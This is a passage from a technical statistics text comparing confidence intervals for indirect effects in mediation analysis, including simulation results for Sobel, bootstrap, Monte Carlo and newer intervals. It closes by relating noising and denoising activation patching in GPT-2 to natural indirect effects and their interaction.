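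| True indirect effect | True b-path in standard errors (n = 150) | Median error of the estimate (n = 150) | Coverage (n = 150) | Coverage (n = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 | 0.4 | −16.4% | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| 0.025 | 0.8 | −15.1% | 96.5% | 94.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | −10.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | −6.2% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| 0.125 | 3.8 | −4.7% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| 0.20 | 6.0 | −2.1% | 94.8% | 94.5% |
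| 0.25 | 7.5 | −1.6% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.50 | 15.0 | −0.1% | 95.5% | 94.5% |

With 150 people, coverage is 99.2% for the weakest effect, then falls to 92.2% and rises back to 95% as the effect grows. The first figure agrees with the calculation above, in which an a-path of 2.5 standard errors and a b-path of zero gave a false positive rate of 0.7%. When the true effect is almost zero, even a short interval around a low estimate usually contains it. A larger effect falls outside more of these short intervals, so coverage drops. Coverage recovers once the b-path is strong enough to make the product nearly normal.

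The deviations are fairly small. At worst, the interval misses the true value 7.8% of the time instead of 5%. With 500 people the lowest coverage is 93.1%, and with 5,000 every setting is within half a percentage point of 95%. Cheng and colleagues consider the interval satisfactory for continuous outcomes with 500 or more people. With a smaller sample, however, an analyst does not know the interval's actual coverage, because it depends on the true paths.

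The median errors in the table are also a sign of skewness. The mean of the estimated products equals the true effect, but their distribution has a long right tail, so their median is below the mean. A standard approximation for mildly skewed distributions puts this gap, as a fraction of the mean, at 1/(A² + B² + 1). For true effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.125, it predicts median errors of −10.5%, −6.2% and −4.7%, the same values as in the simulation.

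Cheng and colleagues divided the median estimated variance by the empirical variance and got ratios between 0.99 and 1.01 in every setting with 150 people. They used the median to prevent outliers from dominating. For the smallest effect, the formulas above imply that the average Sobel variance should be about 14% too large. The median differs from the average because the Sobel variance is skewed. Its median is close to the exact variance, A² + B² + 1, unless both paths are weak. The typical Sobel variance in this design was therefore about right, while a minority of very large ones raised the average. If both paths were zero, the median would be 39% too large.

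An accurate variance does not guarantee an accurate interval, since the ratio was 0.99 both where coverage was 96.5% and where it was 92.2%. Correcting only the average variance, as Goodman's formula does, would still leave a symmetric interval whose width depends on the estimate.

#### A survival model

The excess coverage for weak effects also appears in other models. *Integrative Genomics with Mediation Analysis in a Survival Context* (Nemes, Parris and colleagues, 2013) examined whether extra or missing copies of a gene affect cancer survival by changing the gene's activity. The a-path was an ordinary regression of gene activity on copy number. The b-path was the effect of gene activity on the hazard, the rate at which patients die. The simulations used values based on data from 97 tumours, set the true indirect effect to 0.31, and censored the survival times of about 60% of patients,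 as happens when a study ends before all participants have died.

| Patients | Coverage of the delta-method interval | Width | Intervals entirely below the truth | Intervals entirely above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97.7% | 4.29 | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 97.1% | 2.59 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 75 | 96.9% | 2.01 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 96.0% | 1.67 | 1.5% | 2.5% |

With 1,000 simulated datasets per row, the coverage of an accurate interval should fall between 93.6% and 96.3%, allowing for random variation. Coverage in the first three rows is above that range because the effect is small relative to its standard error. Based on the interval widths, an effect of 0.31 is less than a third of a standard error with 25 patients and less than one standard error with 100. Although 0.31 was far from zero in the researchers' units, it was hard to distinguish from zero with these data.

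The intervals that miss the true value mostly lie above it, which is not the side that skewness predicts. Nemes and colleagues found that the estimator itself was too high on average in samples under 50, which may be part of the reason. The Sobel formula is unlikely to be the only cause, because an interval that allowed for the product's skewness also missed more often above the true value. The prediction from skewness relies on the estimates of a and b being unbiased and roughly normal, which may not be true in small survival studies.

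#### Counts with many zeros

Mediators that are far from normally distributed can cause different problems. Nandi, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Mediation Analysis in Bacterial Vaginosis*, studied whether having several sexual partners raises the risk of bacterial vaginosis by changing the vaginal bacteria. The mediators are counts of DNA sequences from each species, using data from 436 schoolgirls in Kenya. For some species more than 70% of the counts are zero, while others reach tens of thousands.

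Nandi and colleagues estimate the indirect effect in this model by weighting each person according to how probable her bacterial counts would be with and without the exposure. They found that an interval from a simulated distribution of the estimate clearly outperformed the alternatives in small samples, while all the methods performed satisfactorily in large ones. Because this indirect effect is not ab, an analyst of such data cannot use the results for two normal estimates to predict whether a delta-method interval will be too wide or too narrow.

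### What Saunders and Blume hold fixed

The excess described so far is small unless both paths are weak. But Saunders and Blume derive a closed-form variance for the indirect effect, describe the usual approximations as conservative, and give an example in which the Sobel standard error is more than twice theirs.

Their method needs only one regression, that of Y on X and M. The fitted model contains the variance of the b estimate and its covariance with the estimated direct effect, and these two numbers are enough to recover the a estimate. In the simple mediation model, the result is the familiar product, but its variance reduces to

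a²·var(b)

This is the first of the two terms in Sobel's formula. For the reading programme it gives a standard error of 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.048, compared with Sobel's 0.066. The 95% interval is 0.026 to 0.214, which excludes zero, while the Sobel interval includes it.

The term b²·var(a) is missing because Saunders and Blume treat the exposure and the mediator as fixed. In their calculation, each repetition of the study has the same children with the same hours of reading, and only the test scores vary. The estimate of a depends only on exposure and reading time, so it is the same in every repetition and has no sampling error.

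They also give a variance for a mediator that varies between repetitions, and this one does include b²·var(a). They argue that the extra term can be ignored because it is of order 1/n and "becomes negligible in moderate sample sizes". But a²·var(b) is also of order 1/n, so the ratio between the two terms stays the same as the sample grows. In the reading programme, the omitted term is 88% as large as the one they keep, and it would still be 88% as large in a trial of 16,000 children with the same coefficients. Both terms shrink as the sample grows, but so does the interval they determine.

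#### A test of the b-path alone

Dividing ab by its fixed-mediator standard error cancels a and leaves b/SE(b), the z-value of the b-path, which is 2.50 for the reading programme. The strength of the evidence that the programme affects reading time therefore has no effect on whether this interval includes zero.

The most dramatic example that Saunders and Blume give shows the consequence. In data from intensive-care patients, they ask whether severity of illness mediates the relationship between creatinine, a measure of kidney function, and the biomarker S100B. The estimated indirect effect is 28.64. Four methods give these standard errors:

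| Method | What varies between repetitions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and Blume's formula | Outcomes only | 7.12 |
| Residual bootstrap | Outcomes only | 7.06 |
| Sobel's formula | Mediators and outcomes | 17.25 |
| Case bootstrap | Whole patients | 18.74 |

The methods fall into two pairs according to what they allow to vary. The case bootstrap resamples whole patients and does not use the delta method, yet its standard error is slightly larger than Sobel's. This is evidence that the tangent approximation did not more than double Sobel's standard error.

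The z-values of the two paths follow from these figures. The b-path has a z-value of 28.64/7.12 = 4.02. Saunders and Blume omit 17.25² − 7.12² of Sobel's variance, which corresponds to a standard error of 15.7 and gives the a-path a z-value of 28.64/15.7 = 1.82. The relationship between creatinine and severity of illness is therefore not significant at the 5% level. The fixed-mediator interval of 14.54 to 42.74 excludes zero only because it ignores the uncertainty about that relationship.

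In another example, with a cognitive score as the outcome, the formula and Sobel's method both give a standard error of 0.27. The estimated indirect effect is 0.01, so the b-path is about 0.04 standard errors from zero. With b so small, b²·var(a) is nearly zero, so omitting it makes no difference.

The fixed-mediator interval is most misleading when a is zero. Suppose the reading programme had no effect on reading time, and therefore no indirect effect, while b was really 0.30 with a standard error of 0.12. The fixed-mediator interval would exclude zero whenever b was significant, in about 71% of trials. The Sobel interval would exclude it in about 0.7%. With a more precise estimate of b, these figures would approach 100% and 5%.

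#### What their simulations compare

Saunders and Blume simulated 5,000 datasets at each of three sample sizes (50, 100 and 200), with a true indirect effect of 1.5, and compared each method's estimated variance with the empirical variance. Their formula appeared unbiased. Sobel's variance was similar to that of the case bootstrap, and both were still too large at a sample size of 200.

This pattern follows from the algebra if the empirical variance comes from repetitions with a fixed mediator, because Sobel's formula then includes an extra b²·var(a) at every sample size. If the mediator varied, Saunders and Blume's formula would give too small a variance. The simulation therefore confirms that their formula is correct for a fixed mediator, but does not show that Sobel's is wrong for a study of new people.

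Saunders and Blume defend holding the mediator fixed by pointing out that researchers cannot randomise it, and that ordinary regression also treats its predictors as fixed. This is harmless for a single regression coefficient, because the true coefficient is the same whichever predictor values are in the sample. But one of the two factors in the indirect effect is a, the relationship between the exposure and the mediator, and holding both fixed replaces the true a with the sample estimate. Saunders and Blume acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that when both are fixed, their estimate of the true indirect effect is biased to the extent that the sample correlation between exposure and mediator differs from the true one.

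How much the Sobel variance overestimates the true variance depends on what changes when the study is repeated. We treat the reading programme's coefficients as the true values here. If each repetition recruits new children, the variance of the estimate is 0.00465, and the average Sobel variance is 7% too large. If each repetition keeps the same children and reading times and changes only the test scores, the variance is 0.00230, and the average Sobel variance is about double that. A school that wants to know whether the programme would help next year's pupils needs the variance for new children, because their reading time may respond differently.

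## Choosing another interval for a product of coefficients

Most replacements for the Sobel interval use the same two path estimates but don't assume that their product is normally distributed. These intervals differ most from one another when both paths are weak. *Inference under First-Order Degeneracy* proves that no interval can have exactly 95% large-sample coverage for all coefficients near a = b = 0, so each replacement's coverage must be too high or too low for some weak paths.

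### The joint significance test

An analyst who only needs to know whether an indirect effect exists can test the two paths separately and conclude that it does if both are significant. The p-value of this joint test is the larger of the two paths' p-values. In the reading programme, these are 0.008 and 0.012, so the joint test gives 0.012, compared with 0.07 for the Sobel test.

The joint significance test is valid as long as each path's own test is, and it detects more real effects than the Sobel test. *Efficient Adjusted Joint Significance Test and Sobel-Type Confidence Interval for Mediation Effect* (Zhang, 2023) simulated 5,000 datasets of 200 people in which each path was 0.15, or about 2.1 standard errors. The joint test detected the effect in 31% of the datasets and the Sobel test in 12%.

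However, the test gives no interval, so it cannot show how large the effect might be. The partial posterior p-value, which *Assessing Mediational Models* (Biesanz, Falk and Savalei, 2010) adapted from the statistical literature, has the same limitation. In that paper's simulations, it slightly outperformed the existing methods, especially when some data were missing.

### The distribution of the product and the Monte Carlo interval

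If the estimates of a and b are each roughly normal, the distribution of their product is known, although it has no simple formula. The distribution-of-the-product interval takes its limits from that distribution instead of using 1.96 standard errors on both sides. Analysts once looked up the critical values in printed tables, and software now calculates them.

The Monte Carlo interval approximates the same distribution with random numbers:

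1. Draw a value of a from a normal distribution centred on its estimate, with its standard error as the standard deviation.
2. Draw a value of b in the same way and multiply the two. (If the estimates are correlated, draw them jointly.)
3. Repeat many times. A thousand draws is a common minimum, and 100,000 take little time.
4. Sort the products and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

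For the reading programme, numerical integration gives limits of 0.013 and 0.276, and a Monte Carlo run with enough draws will come very close to them. The Sobel interval was −0.009 to 0.249. The two intervals are almost equally wide, but the Monte Carlo interval excludes zero because it is asymmetric, extending 0.107 below the estimate of 0.12 and 0.156 above it.

Whether the interval excludes zero depends only on the two p-values. A product is negative when exactly one of the two draws has the wrong sign. Working out that probability shows that the interval excludes zero when

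p_a + p_b − p_a·p_b < 0.05

or, roughly, when the two p-values add up to less than 0.05. (This is a derivation from the steps above, not a published rule.) If the paths have equal p-values, each must be below about 0.006 for the Sobel interval to exclude zero, 0.025 for the Monte Carlo interval and 0.05 for the joint test. Two paths with p-values of 0.03 therefore pass the joint test, while the Monte Carlo interval includes zero.

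Under the same condition, the Monte Carlo interval excludes zero in about 0.13% of samples when both paths are zero. This false positive rate is 14 times Sobel's but still far below 5%. The Monte Carlo interval corrects the shape of Sobel's interval but still has excess coverage at zero.

This method needs only two coefficients and their standard errors, so a reader can apply it to a published table. It assumes that the standard errors are correct and the estimates are close to normal. In small samples, the estimate of b is not quite normal even when the regression errors are. Van Garderen and van Giersbergen (2024) prove in *Moderating the Mediation Bootstrap for Causal Inference* that it then follows a t-distribution, which has heavier tails. The tutorial *Traditional and Modern Methods for Mediation Analysis* (2015) suggests that a hierarchical Bayesian version, which draws each coefficient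 from its posterior distribution, may suit small samples better. Biesanz and colleagues rated this version and the percentile bootstrap the best of the intervals they compared.

### The percentile bootstrap

An analyst who has the raw data can use the usual bootstrap, which does not assume that the two estimates are normally distributed. For the reading programme, the analyst would draw 160 children at random from the sample with replacement (so some appear more than once and others not at all), fit both regressions to this new sample, and multiply the coefficients. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the products are the limits of the 95% interval.

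The bootstrap keeps each child's exposure, reading time and test score together, so the resamples preserve features of the data that the usual standard errors do not account for, such as errors with unequal spread. It assumes that the children are independent. If some data are missing, the analyst must also handle the missing data in every resample, which some bootstrap software does not do properly.

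When the coefficients are near zero, the percentile bootstrap behaves much like the Monte Carlo interval. In Zhang's simulations with both coefficients at zero, its false positive rate was between 0.08% and 0.12% for samples of 200 to 1,000 people. Van Garderen and van Giersbergen attribute the problem to the shape of the bootstrap distribution. The estimated product has a symmetric distribution when both true coefficients are zero. But the estimated coefficients are never exactly zero, so the bootstrap distribution is skewed, and its shape depends heavily on the estimates.

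### The bias-corrected bootstrap

The bias-corrected (BC) bootstrap uses the same resamples but chooses different percentiles. It starts with the share of resampled products that are below the original estimate. If that share is 50%, the limits stay at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. If it is 55%, the corresponding z-value is 0.126. The method doubles this value, adds the result to −1.96 and to 1.96, and converts the two sums back to percentiles, which moves the limits to the 4.4th and 98.6th percentiles. A variant called BCa also adjusts for skewness.

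For a positive estimate, the correction raises both limits, so the interval excludes zero more often. When both paths are nonzero, this shift accounts for the product's median being closer to zero than its mean. If either path is zero, the interval needs no correction, but the skew of the bootstrap distribution still makes the method shift it away from zero, the true indirect effect.

Van Garderen and van Giersbergen simulated 10,000 datasets for each combination of path strengths and drew 1,999 resamples from each dataset. The table gives coverage with 100 people per dataset. At that sample size, a path of 0.14 is about 1.4 standard errors. The last column is for a double bootstrap, which draws new resamples from each resample.

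| True paths (a, b) | Percentile | Bias-corrected | Double percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| 0, 0.14 | 98.8% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| 0, 0.39 | 94.8% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| 0.14, 0.14 | 96.3% | 91.8% | 85.5% |
| 0.14, 0.39 | 94.3% | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.39, 0.39 | 94.0% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| 0.59, 0.59 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

When both paths are strong, the BC interval is slightly better than the percentile interval, and its misses are more evenly split between the two sides. With both paths at 0.39, the percentile interval fell entirely below the true effect in 4.0% of samples and entirely above it in 2.0%, while the BC interval did each in 2.6%. But the BC interval has a false positive rate of 7.9% when one path is zero and the other is 0.39, and it misses the true effect 8.2% of the time when both paths are weak.

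#### Why recommendations differ

Researchers have given conflicting advice about this method for two decades. In an influential 2004 study, MacKinnon and colleagues called it "the single best method overall" (quoted by van Garderen and van Giersbergen), although they had noticed excess false positives in some conditions. Hayes and Scharkow (2013), in *The Relative Trustworthiness of Inferential Tests of the Indirect Effect*, recommend it to researchers who care most about power. For those more concerned about false positives, they suggest the Monte Carlo or distribution-of-the-product interval, with the percentile bootstrap as a compromise. Biesanz and colleagues advise against the BCa version because its false positive rates are inflated and its coverage is inconsistent.

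Part of the disagreement comes from averaging false positive rates across conditions. Tofighi and Kelley (2020), in *Indirect Effects in Sequential Mediation Models*, compared ten intervals using samples of 50 to 500 people, five coefficient sizes, and normal and non-normal data, with 1,000 datasets per condition. Their model has two mediators in a row, so the indirect effect is a product of three coefficients and the exact figures do not carry over to ab. With normal data and 50 people, the false positive rate in the worst condition was 9.8% for the BC bootstrap and 12.6% for BCa. An earlier study of the same kind of model had reported an average of 7.4% for the BC bootstrap at that sample size, just inside the range of 2.5% to 7.5% that many simulation studies treat as acceptable. In that average, conditions with too few false positives offset those with too many. Such an average is little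 help to an analyst, who has one dataset and does not know the sizes of its two paths.

The simulations largely agree on the facts, so the remaining disagreement is about whether to prioritize power or control of false positives. In *Permutation-based methods for mediation analysis in studies with small sample sizes*, BC and BCa exceeded the nominal false positive rate in all four extreme conditions without an effect, and had the highest power in the conditions with one. In *Correcting the Bias Correction for the Bootstrap Confidence Interval in Mediation Analysis*, Tibbe and Montoya (2022) proposed two milder corrections, which both fell between the percentile and BC bootstraps on power, balance and false positives. When they adjusted the comparison for the inflated false positive rates, the results suggested that the added power might come only from rejecting more often in general. An analyst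 who will accept 8% false positives could get more power from any of these methods by testing at the 8% level, and readers would then know the actual standard.

#### The double bootstrap

The double bootstrap estimates an interval's coverage error and adjusts the nominal level to correct for it. It resamples the data, computes an interval from each resample by resampling again, and counts how often these intervals contain the original estimate, which is treated as the true value. If nominal 95% intervals contain it more than 95% of the time, the method uses a lower nominal level. For one simulated sample of 50 people with coefficient estimates of 0.051 and −0.070, the adjusted level was 77%.

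That narrowing would be right if the true paths were zero, but small estimates also occur when the true paths are not zero. In those samples the estimate is too low, and a narrower interval around it is more likely to miss the true effect. This is why coverage falls to 85.5% when both paths are 0.14. Van Garderen and van Giersbergen conclude that the correction is large when it should be small and vice versa. The correction also required about a million resamples per dataset in their work.

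A percentile-t bootstrap, which divides each resampled error by its Sobel standard error, worked no better for them. Its coverage was about 82% when both paths were 0.14. They consider the ordinary percentile bootstrap the only method they tried that can control coverage, although in the table its coverage is up to one percentage point too low for stronger effects.

### Non-normal data

Tofighi and Kelley's results for skewed data reverse some of the rankings. The table shows coverage in their most extreme condition, where every variable had a skewness of 3 and all three paths were 0.62.

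| People | Monte Carlo, usual standard errors | Monte Carlo, robust standard errors | Percentile bootstrap | BC bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.3% | 83.3% | 90.8% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 73.5% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| 200 | 67.4% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| 500 | 67.5% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

The Monte Carlo interval with the usual standard errors has lower coverage in larger samples. The usual standard errors are too small in these data, and a larger sample does not correct them. In the column for robust ("sandwich") standard errors, where the draws and percentiles are otherwise the same, coverage rises to 92.9%. Tofighi and Kelley suggest that the interval misses more often because it becomes narrower, but narrowing would not reduce coverage if the standard errors were right, because the estimates also become less variable.

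The more likely cause of this is errors of unequal spread, which jointly skewed variables like those in this simulation generally produce. Skewness alone need not cause it, and *SEM-Based Methods to Form Confidence Intervals for Indirect Effect* likewise argues that intervals from standard structural equation models still apply to non-normal data under certain conditions. An analyst with skewed data should therefore check whether the spread of the residuals changes with the predictors, and use robust standard errors or the percentile bootstrap if it does. For data with outliers, *Robust and Efficient Mediation Analysis via Huber Loss* replaces least squares with a method that gives extreme values less weight, then applies a Sobel or distribution-of-the-product interval to the resulting estimates.

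Tofighi and Kelley recommend different methods for testing and for estimation when data are non-normal. With the usual standard errors, the Monte Carlo interval still had an acceptable false positive rate, while the percentile bootstrap sometimes produced too many false positives. This is probably because a test of whether the indirect effect is zero depends mainly on the path that is zero. In the simulation, the two variables connected by a zero path were unrelated, so the errors in that regression had equal spread and its standard error was accurate. In real data, the errors may have unequal spread even when the path is zero.

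### Methods designed for two zero paths

None of the methods described so far brings the false positive rate close to 5% when both paths are zero. Some newer methods do, either by using the data to assess whether both paths are zero or by using a procedure that works in either case.

Roy and colleagues use subsampling to test the indirect effect without knowing the Sobel statistic's variance, which is 1 if only one path is zero and 1/4 if both are. They split the sample into K groups, where K is half the square root of the sample size, rounded down. They compute the Sobel statistic in each group and apply an ordinary t-test to the K values. Because a t-test divides the mean by the observed spread, the unknown variance cancels. The result depends on the random split, so they repeat the procedure 500 times and combine the p-values.

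In their simulations, the method has more accurate false positive rates and more power than the Sobel and joint tests. But it gives no interval, and its groups can be very small. In the trial of metformin in 82 patients, it would use four groups of about 20, too few to rely on large-sample theory safely. Its smallest p-value in that trial was 0.04, which is weak evidence of mediation because it was the smallest of 14. The Sobel p-value for the same pair of variables was 0.27.

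#### The adjusted Sobel interval

To compute the adjusted Sobel interval, Zhang first checks whether the z-values for both paths are smaller in magnitude than √n/log n. If they are, Zhang assumes that both paths are zero and halves the width of the Sobel interval. Otherwise the interval is unchanged. In Zhang's 5,000 simulated datasets of 200 people each, with both paths at zero, the Sobel interval covered the true value every time, and the adjusted interval covered it 94.8% of the time.

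The reading programme shows how abruptly the rule can change the interval. With 160 children, the threshold is 2.49. The a-path's z-value of 2.67 is above it, so the interval remains −0.009 to 0.249. If a trial of 200 children had produced the same estimates and standard errors, the z-value of 2.667 would be just below the threshold of 2.669, and the interval would narrow to between 0.056 and 0.184.

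Zhang proves that coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows with the coefficients fixed. In a finite sample, coverage can still fall below 95% when the paths are weak but nonzero, because the method often treats them as zero. Zhang's coverage simulations include no such case. For two paths of 0.15 and 200 people, as in the power simulation above, numerical integration with independent normal estimates gives coverage of just under 80% for the adjusted interval and about 91% for the ordinary Sobel interval.

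Zhang's adjusted joint significance test applies the same threshold and squares the larger p-value when both z-values are below it. It detected the two paths of 0.15 in 51% of datasets, but it gives more false positives when one path is zero and the other is small. The simulations don't show this because they set every non-zero path in the null cases to 0.5. If b is zero and a is two standard errors from zero, the same kind of calculation gives a false positive rate of about 13% with 200 people. The rate is about 20% with 1,000 people and a three standard errors from zero.

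### An interval that matches the joint test

*Inference under First-Order Degeneracy* gives an interval that can be used without knowing which case applies. For each possible value of the indirect effect, the method finds the pair of coefficients with that product that is closest to the estimates, measuring distance in standard errors. The interval includes the value if this distance is at most 1.96. When the two estimates are independent, the pairs within this distance form a circle of radius 1.96 around the point given by the two z-values, and the interval contains the product of every pair in the circle.

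For the reading programme this gives 0.024 to 0.283. The closest pair with a product of zero is the one that sets the weaker path to zero, so the interval excludes zero exactly when both paths are significant. It therefore provides the confidence interval that the joint significance test lacks, and it has the same conservative false positive rate of 0.25% when both paths are zero. But the paper proves that the interval's large-sample coverage in the mediation model is at least 95% whatever the true coefficients are. Neither the Sobel interval nor Zhang's adjustment has this guarantee. In the paper's reanalysis of a study of teachers' attitudes to gender, the interval for the indirect effect on students of one year with a traditional teacher was entirely below zero, while existing intervals included zero.

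The profile-likelihood interval, available in some structural equation software, contains every value of the indirect effect that a likelihood-ratio test would not reject. In Tofighi and Kelley's simulations with normal data and 50 people, it was among the most accurate methods. With all three paths at 0.36, it covered the true effect 94.9% of the time, compared with 91.5% for both the Monte Carlo interval and the percentile bootstrap. Like the Monte Carlo interval, it was less accurate when the data were strongly non-normal.

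| Situation | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Small effect or sample, errors roughly normal | Profile-likelihood or minimum-distance interval | Still too wide if both paths are zero |
| Non-normal data | Percentile bootstrap | Coverage can be nearer 90% than 95% with fewer than 100 people |
| Only coefficients and standard errors available | Monte Carlo interval | Inherits any error in the published standard errors |
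| Only a test needed | Joint significance test | Low power when both paths are weak |

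## Deciding which effect an activation-patching run estimates

Intervals for a product of coefficients all target ab, but activation patching can estimate two different effects. A researcher can put a corrupted activation into the clean run (noising) or a clean activation into the corrupted run (denoising), and the average effects can differ greatly. The researcher has to choose one before calculating a standard error, because an interval's coverage is defined only for a specified true value. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* attributes much of the confusion in mediation analysis to researchers fitting statistical models before defining the causal quantity they want to estimate.

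### Four runs, two effects and an interaction

As before, x is the clean prompt, x* is the corrupted prompt, and M(x) and M(x*) are a head's activations on them. The prompt and the activation can each be clean or corrupted, which makes four runs. The logit differences below are invented, and the first two come from the earlier example.

| Run | Prompt | Head's activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
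| Y(x) | Clean | Clean | 3.5 |
| Y(x, M(x*)) | Clean | Corrupted | 3.1 |
| Y(x*, M(x)) | Corrupted | Clean | 1.0 |
| Y(x*) | Corrupted | Corrupted | 0.0 |

Noising compares the first two runs and credits the head with 3.5 − 3.1 = 0.4. Denoising compares the last two and credits it with 1.0 − 0.0 = 1.0. (Both effects are written here so that a positive number means the clean activation favours the correct name.) The noising effect minus the denoising effect is

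INT = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x)) + Y(x*)

which is −0.6 in the example. This interaction term is the amount by which the head's effect changes when the rest of the network processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain why INT is hard to avoid in a transformer such as GPT-2. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. A patch changes what one head adds, but whatever reaches the later layers by other routes still comes from the original prompt. Because those layers are nonlinear, their response to the head can depend on what else is in the total. Denoising measures the effect through the head while all routes around it stay at their corrupted values, and noising measures that effect plus INT.

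The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl's version keeps the exposure at x*, so it is the denoising effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that uses the term for the noising effect and calls the denoising effect "pure". Statisticians call INT the mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* defines it for a single person using the same four outcomes.

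Current work uses both directions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, offers both and uses noising by default. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) puts clean activations into the corrupted run in its experiments on multiple-choice questions. Readers therefore cannot compare two published patching scores until they know the direction of each.

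### Why the product ab assumes that the interaction is zero

In the linear mediation model without an XM term, both directions give ab(x − x*). If the outcome equation includes the term hXM, they separate:

- Noising effect: a(b + hx)(x − x*)
- Denoising effect: a(b + hx*)(x − x*)
- INT: ah(x − x*)²

In Valeri and VanderWeele's retirement-home data, INT is 0.610, the total indirect effect (0.860) minus the pure indirect effect (0.250). The model without an interaction term gives an estimate of 0.550, and a Sobel interval around it would not be an interval for either effect, even if its standard error were accurate.

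If the exposure affects the mediator at all, the two effects agree only when h = 0. For this reason, *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* lists the assumption of no interaction among the limitations of the product-of-coefficients method. An analyst of survey data can test whether h = 0 in the regression, and the equivalent check in a network is to patch in both directions and compare the two effects.

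### What each direction can detect

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third. Suppose each is "on" (1) in the clean run and "off" (0) in the corrupted run. The effects of patching A alone follow by arithmetic:

| How the output depends on A and B | Noising A | Denoising A | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
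| Their contributions add | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If an output needs both components A and B, switching A off in the clean run (noising) destroys the output, but switching A on in the corrupted run (denoising) has no effect because B is still off. If either component is enough, noising A has no effect because B is still on. Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Real components rarely fit either case exactly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so noising would still show the remaining 30%.

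Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three patterns among the connections of GPT-2 small. They classed a connection as AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. They then removed connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection changed the output little, removing a second AND connection added little to the damage from the first, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. When the task was to predict the indirect object, the OR connections came almost entirely from heads that have the same function, as would be expected if they were redundant. Most methods for finding circuits (the sets of components responsible for a behaviour) use noising, so they tend to miss some of these redundant parts.

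### How far apart the effects are in GPT-2

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 "Mary and John" prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Known role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the correct name to the output | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) |
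| L9H6 | Copies the correct name to the output | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | Steers the copying heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect that a name has occurred before | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) |

For L9H9, INT is −2.281, almost as large as the denoising effect. For L9H6, the two effects have opposite signs. Patching its clean activation into the corrupted run improves the answer, but so does replacing that activation in the clean run.

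The last two heads are near the top of one ranking and show almost no effect in the other because their function depends on a repeated name, which the corrupted prompt lacks. When the researcher patches their clean activations into that prompt, the later heads have nothing to apply the signal to.

The result for the copying heads is harder to explain. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues also patched all three main copying heads, the noising effect barely changed for three of the four backup heads that most resemble the copying heads. This is evidence against the explanation that backup heads take over when a copying head fails. INT shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which part.

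The 95% intervals are 2.575 ± 0.073 for denoising L9H9 and 0.294 ± 0.037 for noising it. Using 4,000 prompt pairs instead of 1,000 would shrink the margins to about 0.037 and 0.019, but the estimates would still be about 2.28 apart because they are estimates of different effects. A noising interval can cover the average noising effect in 95% of repeated samples while almost never covering the average denoising effect.

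Measuring both takes little compute. Both directions use the same clean and corrupted runs, so a sweep over 144 heads takes 146 passes per prompt pair in one direction and 290 in both. The researcher then has a value of INT for every pair and can also compute a confidence interval for its average.

The gap varies greatly between tasks. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by each effect and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order:

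| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

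The second and third rows use the same model and task, so the drop from 0.919 to 0.509 comes from the choice of corrupted prompt.

### Interaction as curvature

A formula that Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove accounts for much of this pattern:

INT = δ_M · H · δ_B

Here the vector δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and the vector δ_B is the change in everything else that reaches the same point in the residual stream. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference, as computed by the later layers, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the head's output does not change, if nothing else reaching that point changes, or if the later layers add the effects of the two changes.

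The linear model with an XM term is a special case. The mediator changes by a(x − x*), the exposure changes by x − x*, and the mixed second derivative of Y with respect to X and M is h. Multiplying the three gives ah(x − x*)², as above.

This product of two changes has the same form as the small corner of the rectangle that the delta method drops. The corner shrinks as the sample grows because it is a product of estimation errors. But δ_M and δ_B are real differences between the prompts, so running more prompts does not change their size.

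The formula also explains why similar prompts give similar rankings, since a one-word edit usually makes both δs small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked this directly on six heads. They moved each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

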